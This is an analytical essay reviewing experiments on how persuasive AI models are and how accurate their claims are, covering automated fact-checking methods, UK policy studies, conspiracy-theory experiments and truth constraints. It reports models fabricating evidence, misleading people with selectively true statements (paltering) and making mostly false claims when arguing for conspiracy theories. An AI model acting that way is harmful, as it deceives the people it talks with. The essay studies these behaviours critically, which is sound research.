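Scores near the middle are hard to interpret because the instructions defined only the two ends of the scale. A 50 might mean that the claim is half right, that sources disagree on it, or that the checker found no good source for it. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the UK levers study and the voter study, describes 15% to 40% of the UK claims, depending on the model, as "likely misinformation". That term is too strong to cover every claim that scored 50 or less,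 since some may have had the right idea but the wrong number. The full range was also wider than 15% to 40%. Among models without persuasion post-training, the share of inaccurate claims ran from 11% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in the third experiment, to 60% for the smallest Qwen model.

The figures for individual models also depend on how the researchers averaged them. They calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation, then averaged those shares, leaving out conversations with no claims. Suppose a model makes a single claim, which is accurate, in one conversation and 20 claims, 10 of them accurate, in another. The average is 75%, although only 11 of the 21 claims (52%) are accurate. If conversations with many claims tend to be less accurate, this method overstates the share of a model's claims that are accurate.

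### How well the checker agreed with people

To validate the procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 of the messages and score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They averaged the two fact-checkers' results for each message and compared them with the models' results. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88).

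The two fact-checkers agreed less closely with each other. Their counts correlated at 0.78 and their accuracy scores at 0.67. The checker's accuracy scores correlated with one person's at 0.69 and with the other's at 0.84, so it agreed with each of them at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the checker can tell accurate messages from inaccurate ones about as well as a professional can. The correlation of 0.67 between the two fact-checkers also means that professionals often differ over how accurate a political message is.

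As with the counts, a high correlation doesn't show that the overall figure of 81% is right. If people scored three claims at 55, 60 and 90, and the checker scored them at 45, 50 and 80, the correlation would be perfect, but all three claims would count as accurate by the human scores and only one by the checker's. To test the 81%, researchers would have to count how often people and the checker put the same claim on the same side of 50. The reported correlations also compare averages for whole messages, in which errors on individual claims can cancel out.

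The choice of messages probably raised the correlation too. The researchers picked messages with average accuracy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, whereas most messages in the study scored fairly high. Agreement is easier when messages range from very bad to very good than when they are all fairly good. The choice was sensible, because a random sample of 198 would have contained few very inaccurate messages, but agreement on ordinary messages may be lower than 0.84.

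The validation used only messages from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was among the most accurate models and made relatively few claims. It therefore doesn't test how well the checker handled GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which made many more claims and may have cited more obscure figures and studies. A checker could give a low score to a true claim because it can't find the source, or a high score to a false one that many websites repeat. The validation also can't show whether the checker, itself a version of GPT-4o, was more lenient towards GPT-4o than towards other companies' models, which could happen if the two versions had learned the same mistakes.

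The scores may also not be stable over time. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o appeared in both the second and third experiments, with the same 697 political statements and the same eight persuasion strategies. The share of its claims that counted as accurate rose from 80% in the second experiment to 89% in the third, and the share for GPT-4.5 rose from 70% to 81%. Both differences are well outside the margin of error.

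The two models made about as many claims in the third experiment as in the second, so they probably hadn't changed how they argued. A change in the checking seems more likely, since web search results vary and OpenAI may have updated the checker, but the data aren't enough to confirm this. Either way, a gap of 10 points between models from different experiments is weak evidence of a real difference. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, because any change in the checking should affect its randomly assigned groups about equally.

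### Different checkers and different cut-offs

Other researchers have used different procedures. In the experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued either for or against it.

Costello and colleagues based their fact-checking on the procedure from the voter study. A small model from the GPT-5 family extracted the claims, and Sonar Pro, Perplexity's web-searching model, scored them from 0 to 100. They cite the voter study as evidence that Sonar Pro tends to agree with professional fact-checkers. But that study was about elections, and the agreement may not extend to claims about the moon landing or the assassination of John F. Kennedy. In the voter study, Lin and colleagues also used the checker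 to compare models arguing for the right and for the left, so a political lean in the checker would distort that comparison.

The conspiracy experiments were also stricter about which claims to count. The models made about 35 claims per conversation, but the researchers analysed only the 12 or 13 that were concrete enough to check and relevant to the theory. They discarded vague generalities, inferences, value judgements and truisms. To calculate the share of false claims, they included only claims that supported the model's assigned side and counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40.

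An invented example shows how much these rules matter. A model argues that a city should ban cars from its centre, and the last column gives scores a checker might assign.

| Statement | The facts | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The neighbouring city banned cars from its centre in 2022." | It did. | True | 95 |
| "Half the households in this city have no car." | The figure is 30%. | False | 15 |
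| "A bus ticket costs only £2." | The fare rose to £2.50 last month. | Outdated | 45 |
| "Everyone deserves a calmer city centre." | This is a value judgement. | Uncheckable | None |
| "Shop sales in the neighbouring city's centre rose by 10% in the year after the ban." | They did, but sales rose by 15% in similar cities without a ban. | True but misleading | 90 |

Four of the statements receive a score. Two are inaccurate (50%) by the cut-off in the UK levers study, but only one is false (25%) by the cut-off in the conspiracy experiments. The filters can widen or narrow this gap. If the model had added that "cities everywhere are rethinking the car", the UK procedure might have counted this as a claim and scored it at 80, which would lower the inaccurate share to two in five (40%). The conspiracy procedure would have discarded it as too vague, leaving the share at 25%.

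Published error rates from two studies don't show which kind of argument is less accurate, because the studies counted claims differently. When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, 22.8% of the claims that Costello and colleagues counted were false. The rate in the UK levers study, where models argued about topics such as housing, was 19%. The 22.8% leaves out claims that scored from 40 to 50, which would have counted as inaccurate in the UK study, and this lowers the figure. It also leaves out vague claims, which are easier to get right, and this raises it. The checkers and topics differed as well.

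Vagueness can also affect comparisons within a study. "Many households have no car" is harder to get wrong than "half the households have no car". Models given the information prompt were told to give exact figures and name particular studies, which creates more opportunities for mistakes that a checker can find. Some of the difference in accuracy between two prompts could therefore come from how specific the claims are. This only partly excuses the errors, because a precise but wrong figure still misinforms the reader and may be more convincing than a vague statement.

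A claim that was correct when the model made it could have been wrong by the time the checker scored it. The UK conversations took place between December 2024 and May 2025, and the checking ran from April to May 2025. The extraction prompt told GPT-4o to keep any dates that a message gave, but a present-tense claim, such as the one about the bus fare, often has none. A model may also repeat an old figure because it learned from old text, and the score doesn't distinguish old figures from invented ones.

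### Accurate claims in an unsound argument

The statement about shop sales scores 90 because it is true. But the model uses it to suggest that the ban helped shops, which the comparison with similar cities doesn't support. A checker that scores one claim at a time will usually miss this, because the fault is in what the model left out. If the model dropped its false and outdated statements, all its remaining checkable claims would count as accurate, but the argument would still mislead people about the shops.

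Inaccurate claims also differ in how much they matter to the conclusion. Whether a bus ticket costs £2 or £2.50 makes little difference to the case for a ban. The share of households with a car matters more, since a ban is harder to justify if it inconveniences 70% of households instead of half. The percentage of inaccurate claims gives both errors the same weight.

In the three conspiracy experiments that used GPT-4o, most of what the model said in support of the theories was accurate, even though most of the theories were false. Costello and colleagues had the theories scored in the same way as the claims, and 91% were false by the cut-off of 40, while only 2% scored 60 or more. When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for the theories, its claims averaged 67.5 out of 100. In a fourth experiment, with newer models, more than 80% of the claims that Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made for the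 theories were false. The researchers distinguish the truth of each claim (local truth) from the truth of the conclusion (global truth). They found signs of paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true, even when they told the model to argue truthfully.

A checker can score a conclusion about a conspiracy theory because the conclusion is itself a factual claim. Most political conclusions also depend on values, which a web search can't settle. For example, whether the UK should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more depends partly on how someone weighs future harm against present bills.

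A reader can still judge whether the evidence in a conversation supports the factual parts of the case, such as how much a policy would cut emissions, and whether the model left out something that would change a reasonable person's mind. The accuracy percentages don't measure either of these. The reader would need to know the subject and read the whole conversation, and two such readers would probably disagree more often than the two fact-checkers did.

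## When more persuasive models are less accurate

In the UK levers study, most changes that made models more persuasive also lowered the share of their claims that the checker rated accurate (above 50 out of 100). The table lists each change for which Hackenburg and colleagues reported both persuasion and accuracy.

| What changed | Models | Change in persuasive effect, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
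|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt, compared with the other seven prompts | GPT-4o (March 2025) | Increase | −16 (78% to 62%) |
| Information prompt, compared with the other seven prompts | GPT-4.5, second experiment | Increase | −14 (70% to 56%) |
| Information prompt, compared with the other seven prompts | GPT-4.5, third experiment | Increase | −10 (82% to 72%) |
| OpenAI's updates between August 2024 and March 2025 | GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
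| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Ten times as much compute in initial training | Open models with the same chat training | +1.83 | Increase |

Although the information prompt was an instruction to provide high-quality facts and evidence, it lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in the most persuasive models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost significantly less accuracy with the same prompt. It also gained less persuasiveness and made fewer additional claims, so the models that responded most strongly to the prompt lost the most accuracy.

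These comparisons are fairly strong evidence about causes because the researchers randomly assigned participants to prompts, to the reward model and to the two versions of GPT-4o, and made each comparison within a single experiment. A change in the checker between experiments could explain why GPT-4.5 appeared more accurate in the third experiment than in the second, but it can't explain why the information prompt lowered accuracy in both. Hackenburg and colleagues also found much the same pattern when they used average scores instead of the cut-off of 50.

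Some of the 10 to 16 points could come from the information prompt, which required specific claims, and these are easier to fault than vague ones. This is less likely to explain the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, because both were given the same eight prompts, although the newer version may still have made more specific claims.

The reward model reduced accuracy by much less, 2.22 points, which means about two more inaccurate claims in every hundred. It increased persuasion about as much as the information prompt did, so the tradeoff varies a great deal between methods.

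### The most persuasive conversations

A campaign that wanted to persuade as many people as possible would combine the most effective model, prompt and training. To estimate the effect of doing so, Hackenburg and colleagues used a random forest to predict the change in opinion for each combination in their experiments. They then measured how far participants' opinions had actually moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Each prediction came from a random forest fitted to other conversations, so the team did not select participants simply because they had been easy to persuade.

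| | Average conversation | Conversations predicted to be most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed, in points | 15.2 | About 26 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (calculated) | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Accurate claims per conversation (calculated) | 4.7 | 15.5 |

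The claim figures come from the 2025 preprint. In the accepted version they are 22.5 claims and 30.0%, which makes little difference. The last two rows are the average number of claims multiplied by the average share that were accurate or inaccurate. They are approximate, because multiplying the averages is exact only if accuracy doesn't vary with the number of claims in a conversation.

The share of claims that were inaccurate nearly doubled, and the models made four times as many claims, so the number of inaccurate claims rose about sevenfold. Someone in one of these conversations would read six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also more than three times as many accurate ones. Whether they end up better or worse informed depends on which claims they remember and how much each one matters to the issue, which the percentages don't measure.

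Another way to look at the figures is to ask how accurate the extra claims were. The most persuasive conversations contained 16.5 more claims than the average one, and about 5.7 of these, or 34%, were inaccurate. That is twice the average rate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the extra claims look worse still. If it made about 25 claims with the information prompt and 10 with the others, its inaccurate claims rose from 2.2 to 9.5, so nearly half of the 15 extra claims were inaccurate. (This is only a way of accounting for the difference. A model with the information prompt writes a different conversation, rather than the same one with 15 claims added at the end.)

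The comparison with the average conversation exaggerates the effect of optimizing any one model for persuasion. The average includes models that were much less persuasive to begin with and prompts that called for few facts, so optimization doesn't account for all of the difference between the two columns. The rows for individual methods in the first table are better evidence of how each method affects accuracy.

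### Where persuasion and accuracy rose together

Among open models that the researchers had trained for chat in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. About 60% of the smallest Qwen model's claims were inaccurate, and its persuasive effect was only 1.2 points, compared with roughly 30% and more than 5 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A very small model seems to do badly at both because it has little factual knowledge and writes poorly.

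Commercial models trained with more compute were not consistently more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama, even though GPT-4.5 was trained with hundreds of times as much compute. The share for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's. Grok-3 was also about as inaccurate as much smaller models, and it was only slightly more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was far more accurate.

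Supervised fine-tuning is the other exception. It raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.89 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. One plausible reason is that many of the example conversations were with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models in the study. The Llama models may have learned to imitate its choice of claims, or its caution, but not whatever made the chosen conversations persuasive.

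Llama models with both fine-tuning and the reward model were 2 to 3 points more persuasive than those with neither. If the two methods' effects on accuracy add up, as the researchers' analysis assumes, models with both were also about 2.7 points more accurate (4.89 minus 2.22). A developer could therefore make these models more persuasive and more accurate, at least when about three in ten of their claims are inaccurate to begin with. Commercial models that have already had a lot of training may have less to gain.

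These results suggest that accuracy falls when someone pushes a given model to make more claims or selects its replies only for their persuasive effect, not whenever persuasiveness increases. Larger models tend to be both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones, whereas the information prompt makes a given model more persuasive but less accurate.

The evidence for the narrower pattern is also limited. It comes from one prompt, one reward model and one pair of commercial models, and the same team tested them all with the same automated checker. The prompt result is the best supported, because it appeared in two models and, for GPT-4.5, in two experiments. The paper's abstract describes the fall in accuracy as systematic, which is reasonable for the methods that worked best but could suggest that every method of making models more persuasive makes them equally less accurate.

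### Running out of good facts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where several of the researchers work, summarized the study in *How do AI models persuade?* The summary suggests that a model asked for more and more information may eventually run out of facts it can state reliably and start to produce weaker material. AISI offers this as one possible explanation and has not yet tested it.

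The same model could be less accurate when asked to say more. Suppose it knows ten facts that support a policy and gets 95% of them right, but gets only half of any further claims right. If it makes 8 claims, 95% will be accurate. If it makes 25, it will get 9.5 of the first ten and 7.5 of the other fifteen right, for an overall accuracy of 68%.

The information prompt's results largely fit the explanation that models run short of good facts as they make more claims. Accuracy fell most in the models that increased their claims the most, and the extra claims were much less accurate than the rest. However, the same results would appear if the prompt made every claim less reliable from the first message. Comparing early and late claims in the same conversation would help distinguish the two explanations, because the first few claims should stay accurate only if the problem is a shortage of good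 facts.

A shortage of facts is a poor explanation for why the newer version of GPT-4o was less accurate than the older one. There are surely more than ten well-established facts about a subject like net zero or the pension age, yet with the seven other prompts the newer version made fewer than ten claims per conversation, and only 78% were accurate. The older version averaged 89% across all eight prompts, so most of the 12.53-point gap was present even when the newer version made few claims.

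### Getting the details wrong

The problem may instead be the kind of fact that a model uses. A language model learns facts from patterns in its training text, so it is usually reliable on those that appear often. It will probably state correctly that the UK passed its net zero target into law in 2019. But the effect of a heat pump scheme on bills in one small town may appear in the training text only once or twice, so the model can produce a figure that has the right form and a believable size but is wrong.

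The information prompt would make such errors more common because it elicits exact figures and named studies, which are often obscure. On this account, a model could make errors in its first message, even with plenty of simpler facts still available. The account also explains why larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with the same chat training, since larger models can retain more of their training data.

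A smaller share of GPT-3.5's claims were inaccurate than of GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-3.5 almost certainly had less factual knowledge. Accuracy therefore depends on the kinds of claims a model makes as well as on its knowledge, and GPT-3.5 may have kept to safer, more general statements.

Both accounts predict more errors when someone asks a model for more facts, so the existing results can't easily distinguish them. Researchers could test them by letting a model search the web while it argues. If the errors come mainly from poor recall, search should remove most of them. If the position has few strong facts in its favour, search will help less, because the model will still have to overstate weak evidence or stop making new claims.

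### Rewarding what sounds right

A third possible explanation applies to training with the reward model, which learned to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, not whether a claim was true. Participants had no fact-checker, so a plausible but incorrect figure could persuade them as much as a correct one, or more.

Suppose a policy cut waiting times by a fifth. One candidate reply gives the correct figure, and another says the policy cut them by half. If the reward model predicts a rise of 9 points for the first and 11 for the second, the participant receives the second. This happens without any intent to deceive, because the persuading model's errors vary in size and direction, and the selection favours those that help its case.

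The fall of 2.22 points fits this explanation, but it is small enough to suggest that selection only weakly favoured errors. The team chose the highest-scoring of 12 replies at every turn, so a strong tendency for inaccurate replies to score higher would have produced a much larger drop. Part of the drop probably came from the increase in the number of claims. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, and the information prompt lowered the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by about 1 point for each extra claim. At that rate, the additional claims would account for roughly half of the drop, but this estimate is rough because it applies one model's rate to another.

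The same mechanism can't explain the effect of the information prompt, which changed neither the model's weights nor the method for choosing its replies. All eight prompts also asked the model to persuade, so a general tendency to distort facts when persuading should have affected all of them. The mechanism might explain the change in GPT-4o if OpenAI trained the newer version on approval from people who didn't check its facts, but the cause of this large drop in accuracy remains unknown.

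Whether the inaccurate claims themselves add to persuasion is a separate question. All three explanations work even if they add nothing.

### Accuracy in newer models

Hackenburg and colleagues found a worrying decline in accuracy among the newest and largest models of early 2025, but later results are more mixed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI models averaged about 37 claims per conversation, far more than in even the most persuasive conversations of the earlier study. Some of these models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate, so making more claims doesn't always mean making less accurate ones.

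The large differences in accuracy between models are the best evidence that developers have a good deal of control over the tradeoff. The models had the same instructions and argued about the same ten policies, so the prompt alone can't explain these differences. The more accurate models may still have been less persuasive, but that would be difficult to establish either way with only a handful of models.

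The comparison with human experts is also useful because the earlier study had no human persuaders, so it could not show whether an inaccuracy rate of 19% was worse than what voters would hear from a campaigner. The comparison also helps in judging the wider effects of AI persuasion, which depend partly on how truthful the persuasion it replaces would have been.

However, accuracy is usually measured as the share of claims that are accurate, so a model can score higher than a human debater and still make more errors. Suppose a debater makes 4 claims and 80% are accurate, while a model makes 37 and 90% are accurate. The debater's listener hears about one inaccurate claim and three accurate ones, while the model's listener hears about four inaccurate claims and 33 accurate ones.

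Newer models can be much less accurate than older ones when there is little true evidence for their side. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, most of the claims that Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made in support of the theories were false, while most of GPT-4o's were accurate. The exact gap is uncertain because GPT-4o was tested in separate experiments, with theories from different participants. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that models don't have to invent facts when few true ones support their side.

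## Whether false claims persuade better than true ones

The methods that made models more persuasive in the UK levers study often also made them less accurate, but this doesn't show that the inaccurate claims caused the increase in persuasion. False claims might persuade better than true ones, because a model that isn't limited to true claims can use whatever figure best supports its case. They might persuade equally well, with inaccuracy being a by-product of making many claims, some of them wrong. Or they might persuade less well, because listeners notice that something seems wrong and discount the claim or stop trusting the model.

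Suppose a model has made ten true claims for free school meals. The three hypotheses predict different results if someone changes the list.

| Hypothesis | A false claim replaces a true one | A false claim is added to the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood adds force | Persuasion rises | Persuasion rises by more than another true claim would raise it |
| Inaccuracy is a by-product | No change | Persuasion rises as much as another true claim would raise it |
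| Listeners notice | Persuasion falls | Persuasion rises by less, or falls |

If listeners respond to true and false claims alike, a model that has run out of accurate facts can still become more persuasive by making up false ones. False claims could therefore add to persuasion even if they are a by-product.

### Telling a model to make things up

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model using the ordinary information prompt. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points. The persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .157). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −1.7 to 0.3 points, so the instruction to fabricate probably added at most about 0.3 points.

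This is reasonable evidence that telling a model to lie doesn't make it much more persuasive, but very weak evidence about whether false claims persuade better than true ones, because the instruction hardly changed how many false claims the model made. In a conversation with ten claims, an increase of 2.51 percentage points means about one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations. Even if a false claim increased persuasion by twice the 0.30 points associated with each additional claim in the study, replacing one true claim with a false one in every four conversations would add less than 0.1 points. The model may have ignored most of the instruction, or it may already have been inventing details.

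In its other test, the team predicted the average change in opinion in every condition of its experiments from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. If false claims were more persuasive than true ones, 20 claims with 8 inaccurate should change opinions more than 20 claims with 4 inaccurate. With the total held constant, the researchers found no significant positive association between the number of inaccurate claims and opinion change in any of the three experiments.

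This result is more informative than the fabrication test because accuracy varied much more. However, the conditions also differed in model, prompt and training. A model that makes many mistakes may argue badly in other ways, which could hide an advantage of false claims. Conditions with more claims also tended to have more inaccurate ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of inaccuracy from the effect of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that they found some evidence for the by-product explanation, and that level of confidence seems about right.

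### Whether listeners notice

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (an R-squared of 0.89), and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The opposite would be expected if listeners discounted false claims. The paper suggests that the number of claims drives persuasion whether or not they are accurate.

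That gap is weak evidence, because 13 groups is a small sample and an automated checker decided which claims were accurate. Any errors it made would weaken the measured link between accuracy and persuasion, even if listeners did discount false claims.

Participants' own ratings are more direct evidence. After each conversation, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". In the expert comparison, these ratings had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Noise may have weakened the correlation, because a human persuader might make only three or four claims, and one doubtful score then moves the share by 25 percentage points or more. But this is unlikely to hide a strong ability to spot false claims.

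Neither UK study randomized whether the persuader argued for a true or a false claim, which is difficult to do with policies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) could do so because it used questions with known answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants chose between two answers, rated their confidence, and then chatted for up to five minutes with a model that argued for an assigned answer. In the key conversations, the model always disagreed with the participant, who had been right about half the time.

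In the first two experiments, 251 students each discussed the question they had been least sure about. In the first experiment, the model persuaded 76% of students when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment also found no advantage in arguing for the right answer.

An exploratory analysis of all four experiments did find an advantage for true claims, with success rates of 81% for right answers and 71% for wrong ones. The estimated advantage grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about 1 percentage point among those who were 50% confident to 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of it came from people who were confident in a correct answer and hard to talk out of it, so listeners can evidently resist a false argument, but mainly when they already know the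 answer.

Participants were much worse at working out that the model was unreliable. In the third experiment, some of them talked with a model that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. It then argued against an answer that they had right and were very sure of. When participants had not been told the correct answers along the way, this model still persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% for a model that had been right every time, though the difference was not significant. When they got feedback after each question, the model that had been wrong persuaded 21%, and the model that had been right persuaded 67%. People rarely get this kind of feedback on political arguments.

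The truth had an advantage partly because GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned its position, almost always when it was arguing for a wrong answer. Without the conversations in which it did so, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained.

Jones and colleagues also report one result suggesting that deception makes arguments more persuasive. Misleading statements, which are technically true but point towards the wrong answer, were associated with about 50% higher odds of success. But the human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading, and the researchers did not randomize the use of such statements.

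### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

For the first two conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues kept only participants who were unsure about their chosen theory, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for the theory or against it. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both studies, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence.

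| Study | Participants | Model's position | Change in belief, in points | Share of claims scoring below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 in total | For the theory | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| 1 | | Against the theory | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 814 in total | For the theory | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| 2 | | Against the theory | −12.9 | 4.5% |

The two sides did not differ significantly in how far they moved people in either study, although the intervals are compatible with a gap of up to about 4 points. In Study 2, the model arguing for the theories made false claims five times as often as the model arguing against them, but was about as persuasive. This is evidence against the view that listeners notice and discount false claims. Costello and colleagues describe the process as "truth-blind" from the listener's side, because people can't check facts during a conversation.

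The false claims may not have been necessary to persuade people. In the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, belief in the theories still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2. However, the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and these conversations may have been about theories with more evidence behind them.

However, these experiments compare two sides of an argument, not true and false versions of the same claim. Most of the theories were false, so the model arguing for them had the weaker case and may have needed invented evidence to be equally persuasive. A later experiment with a truth constraint suggests that it did. False claims could therefore help a model a good deal, especially where true evidence is lacking, even if each one is no more persuasive than a true claim.

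Participants in both studies also rated the model higher when it argued for the theory. In Study 1, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the model arguing against, and said it gave them more new information. One reason may be that they had picked theories they half believed, so the model arguing for the theory was partly agreeing with them. These ratings are weaker evidence than the changes in belief, because in the same paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, participants gave higher ratings to the models that argued against the theories.

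In Study 1, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory than when it argued for one, a difference in favour of the truth that the averages don't show. Belief moved by 40 points or more in the model's direction for 16% of people who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

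Some of this difference could come from the scale. A person had to start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by 40. The average starting belief was about 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. The comparison was also post hoc, although the researchers found the same pattern in a later experiment.

### Correcting the false belief

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory later received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and was told to rebut each false claim in it.

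After the correction, belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 points in Study 2, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it started. One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the model argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after the correction.

The correction reduced participants' belief in the theory to below its starting level, but hearing the case for the theory first may still have left them believing it more than they otherwise would have. People who heard only the case against it ended 12.1 and 12.9 points below their starting belief. Those who heard the case for it and then a correction ended roughly 6 to 10 points higher than that. The comparison is imperfect because the correction focused on the false claims in the first conversation rather than on the theory as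 a whole.

The correction also came under unusually favorable conditions. It arrived within minutes, from a model with access to exactly what the participant had been told, and after an admission that the first model might have misled them. A voter misled by a campaign's chatbot would be unlikely to have any of these advantages, and might not see a correction until after voting. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because the researchers had made the right answer obvious.

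### From conspiracy theories to policy

Policy conclusions depend partly on values, so a policy dispute often has no true side that could be more persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, similarly note that contested political issues typically have reasonably compelling arguments on both sides, and that their results might differ for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

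This limits what we can learn about politics from the equal effects of arguing for and against conspiracy theories. If both sides of a policy debate have plenty of true evidence, a model has less need to invent any, so being free to lie should help it less. On a narrow question with little evidence, such as what a new scheme would do to rents in one town, inventing evidence might help more.

The finding that people can't easily spot false claims seems more likely to carry over. It appeared in conversations about both British policies and conspiracy theories. The students' resistance depended on knowing the answer, but people are often confident about a policy for other reasons. Someone's values may make them certain that immigration should fall, even if they have no idea whether a figure about visas is right.

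A warning can make people more resistant to persuasion. Orchinik and Rand showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which position the model would argue for made no significant further difference. But the warning gave people no way to tell false claims from true ones, so they may have discounted accurate claims as well.

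For policy arguments, the by-product explanation fits the evidence best, since inaccurate claims seem to persuade about as well as accurate ones. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing models and persuaders that differed in many other ways. A cleaner test would give two randomly assigned groups the same argument, with correct figures for one group and exaggerated figures for the other. The exaggeration would need to be large enough to matter, unlike the 2.51-point change in the UK fabrication test.

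## Whether a persuasive model can be kept accurate

The simplest way to make a persuasive model more accurate is to instruct it to be accurate, which is called a truth constraint. Costello and colleagues tried this with 818 Americans in Study 3 of their conspiracy experiments. They used the same standard version of GPT-4o as in Study 2, but the new prompt required accurate and truthful arguments, where the old one had permitted the model to invent evidence. The new prompt also told the model to aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

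### A truth constraint on conspiracy theories

| Model's position | Measure | Free to invent evidence (Study 2) | Truth constraint (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the theory | Claims scoring below 40 | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| For the theory | Change in belief, in points | +11.9 | +4.55 |
| Against the theory | Claims scoring below 40 | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Against the theory | Change in belief, in points | −12.9 | −10.98 |

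When the model argued for a theory, the constraint removed about three-quarters of the model's false claims and more than 60% of the model's effect on belief. When the model argued against a theory, its effect fell by about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Costello and colleagues recruited the two samples separately and did not preregister Study 3. Its participants were about 11 years younger on average, but age did not predict how easily people changed their minds across the four studies. A sample that was harder to persuade should also have resisted the case against the theories. The new prompt is therefore the most likely cause of the drop.

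The constraint seems to have worked partly because the model sometimes stopped doing what the prompt asked. It made no attempt to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Jones and colleagues saw the same tendency in their quiz experiments.

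Second, the model was less persuasive even when it did argue for the theory. For belief to rise by 4.55 points overall, it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85.2% of conversations. The overall rise was about 7.4 points smaller than in Study 2. Weaker arguments account for roughly 4 points of that drop, and the model's failure to argue its side for roughly 3. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model arguing the other side, but by this calculation the weaker arguments mattered at least as much. They may have mattered more, because the theories the model did argue for were probably those with the most true evidence behind them.

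Study 3 is good evidence that a truth constraint weakens arguments for false conclusions. It is weaker evidence about political arguments, where a model may have plenty of true evidence to use and still get many details wrong, as the most persuasive models in the UK levers study did. The closest comparison is the model arguing against the theories, which lost little or no persuasiveness under the constraint. But fewer than one in twenty of its claims had been false without the constraint, so there was almost nothing to remove.

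### Four newer models

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models, all among the most capable at the time. The prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from the developers' training and safeguards.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Attempted to do so | False claims | Change in belief, in points (95% interval) |
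|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) |

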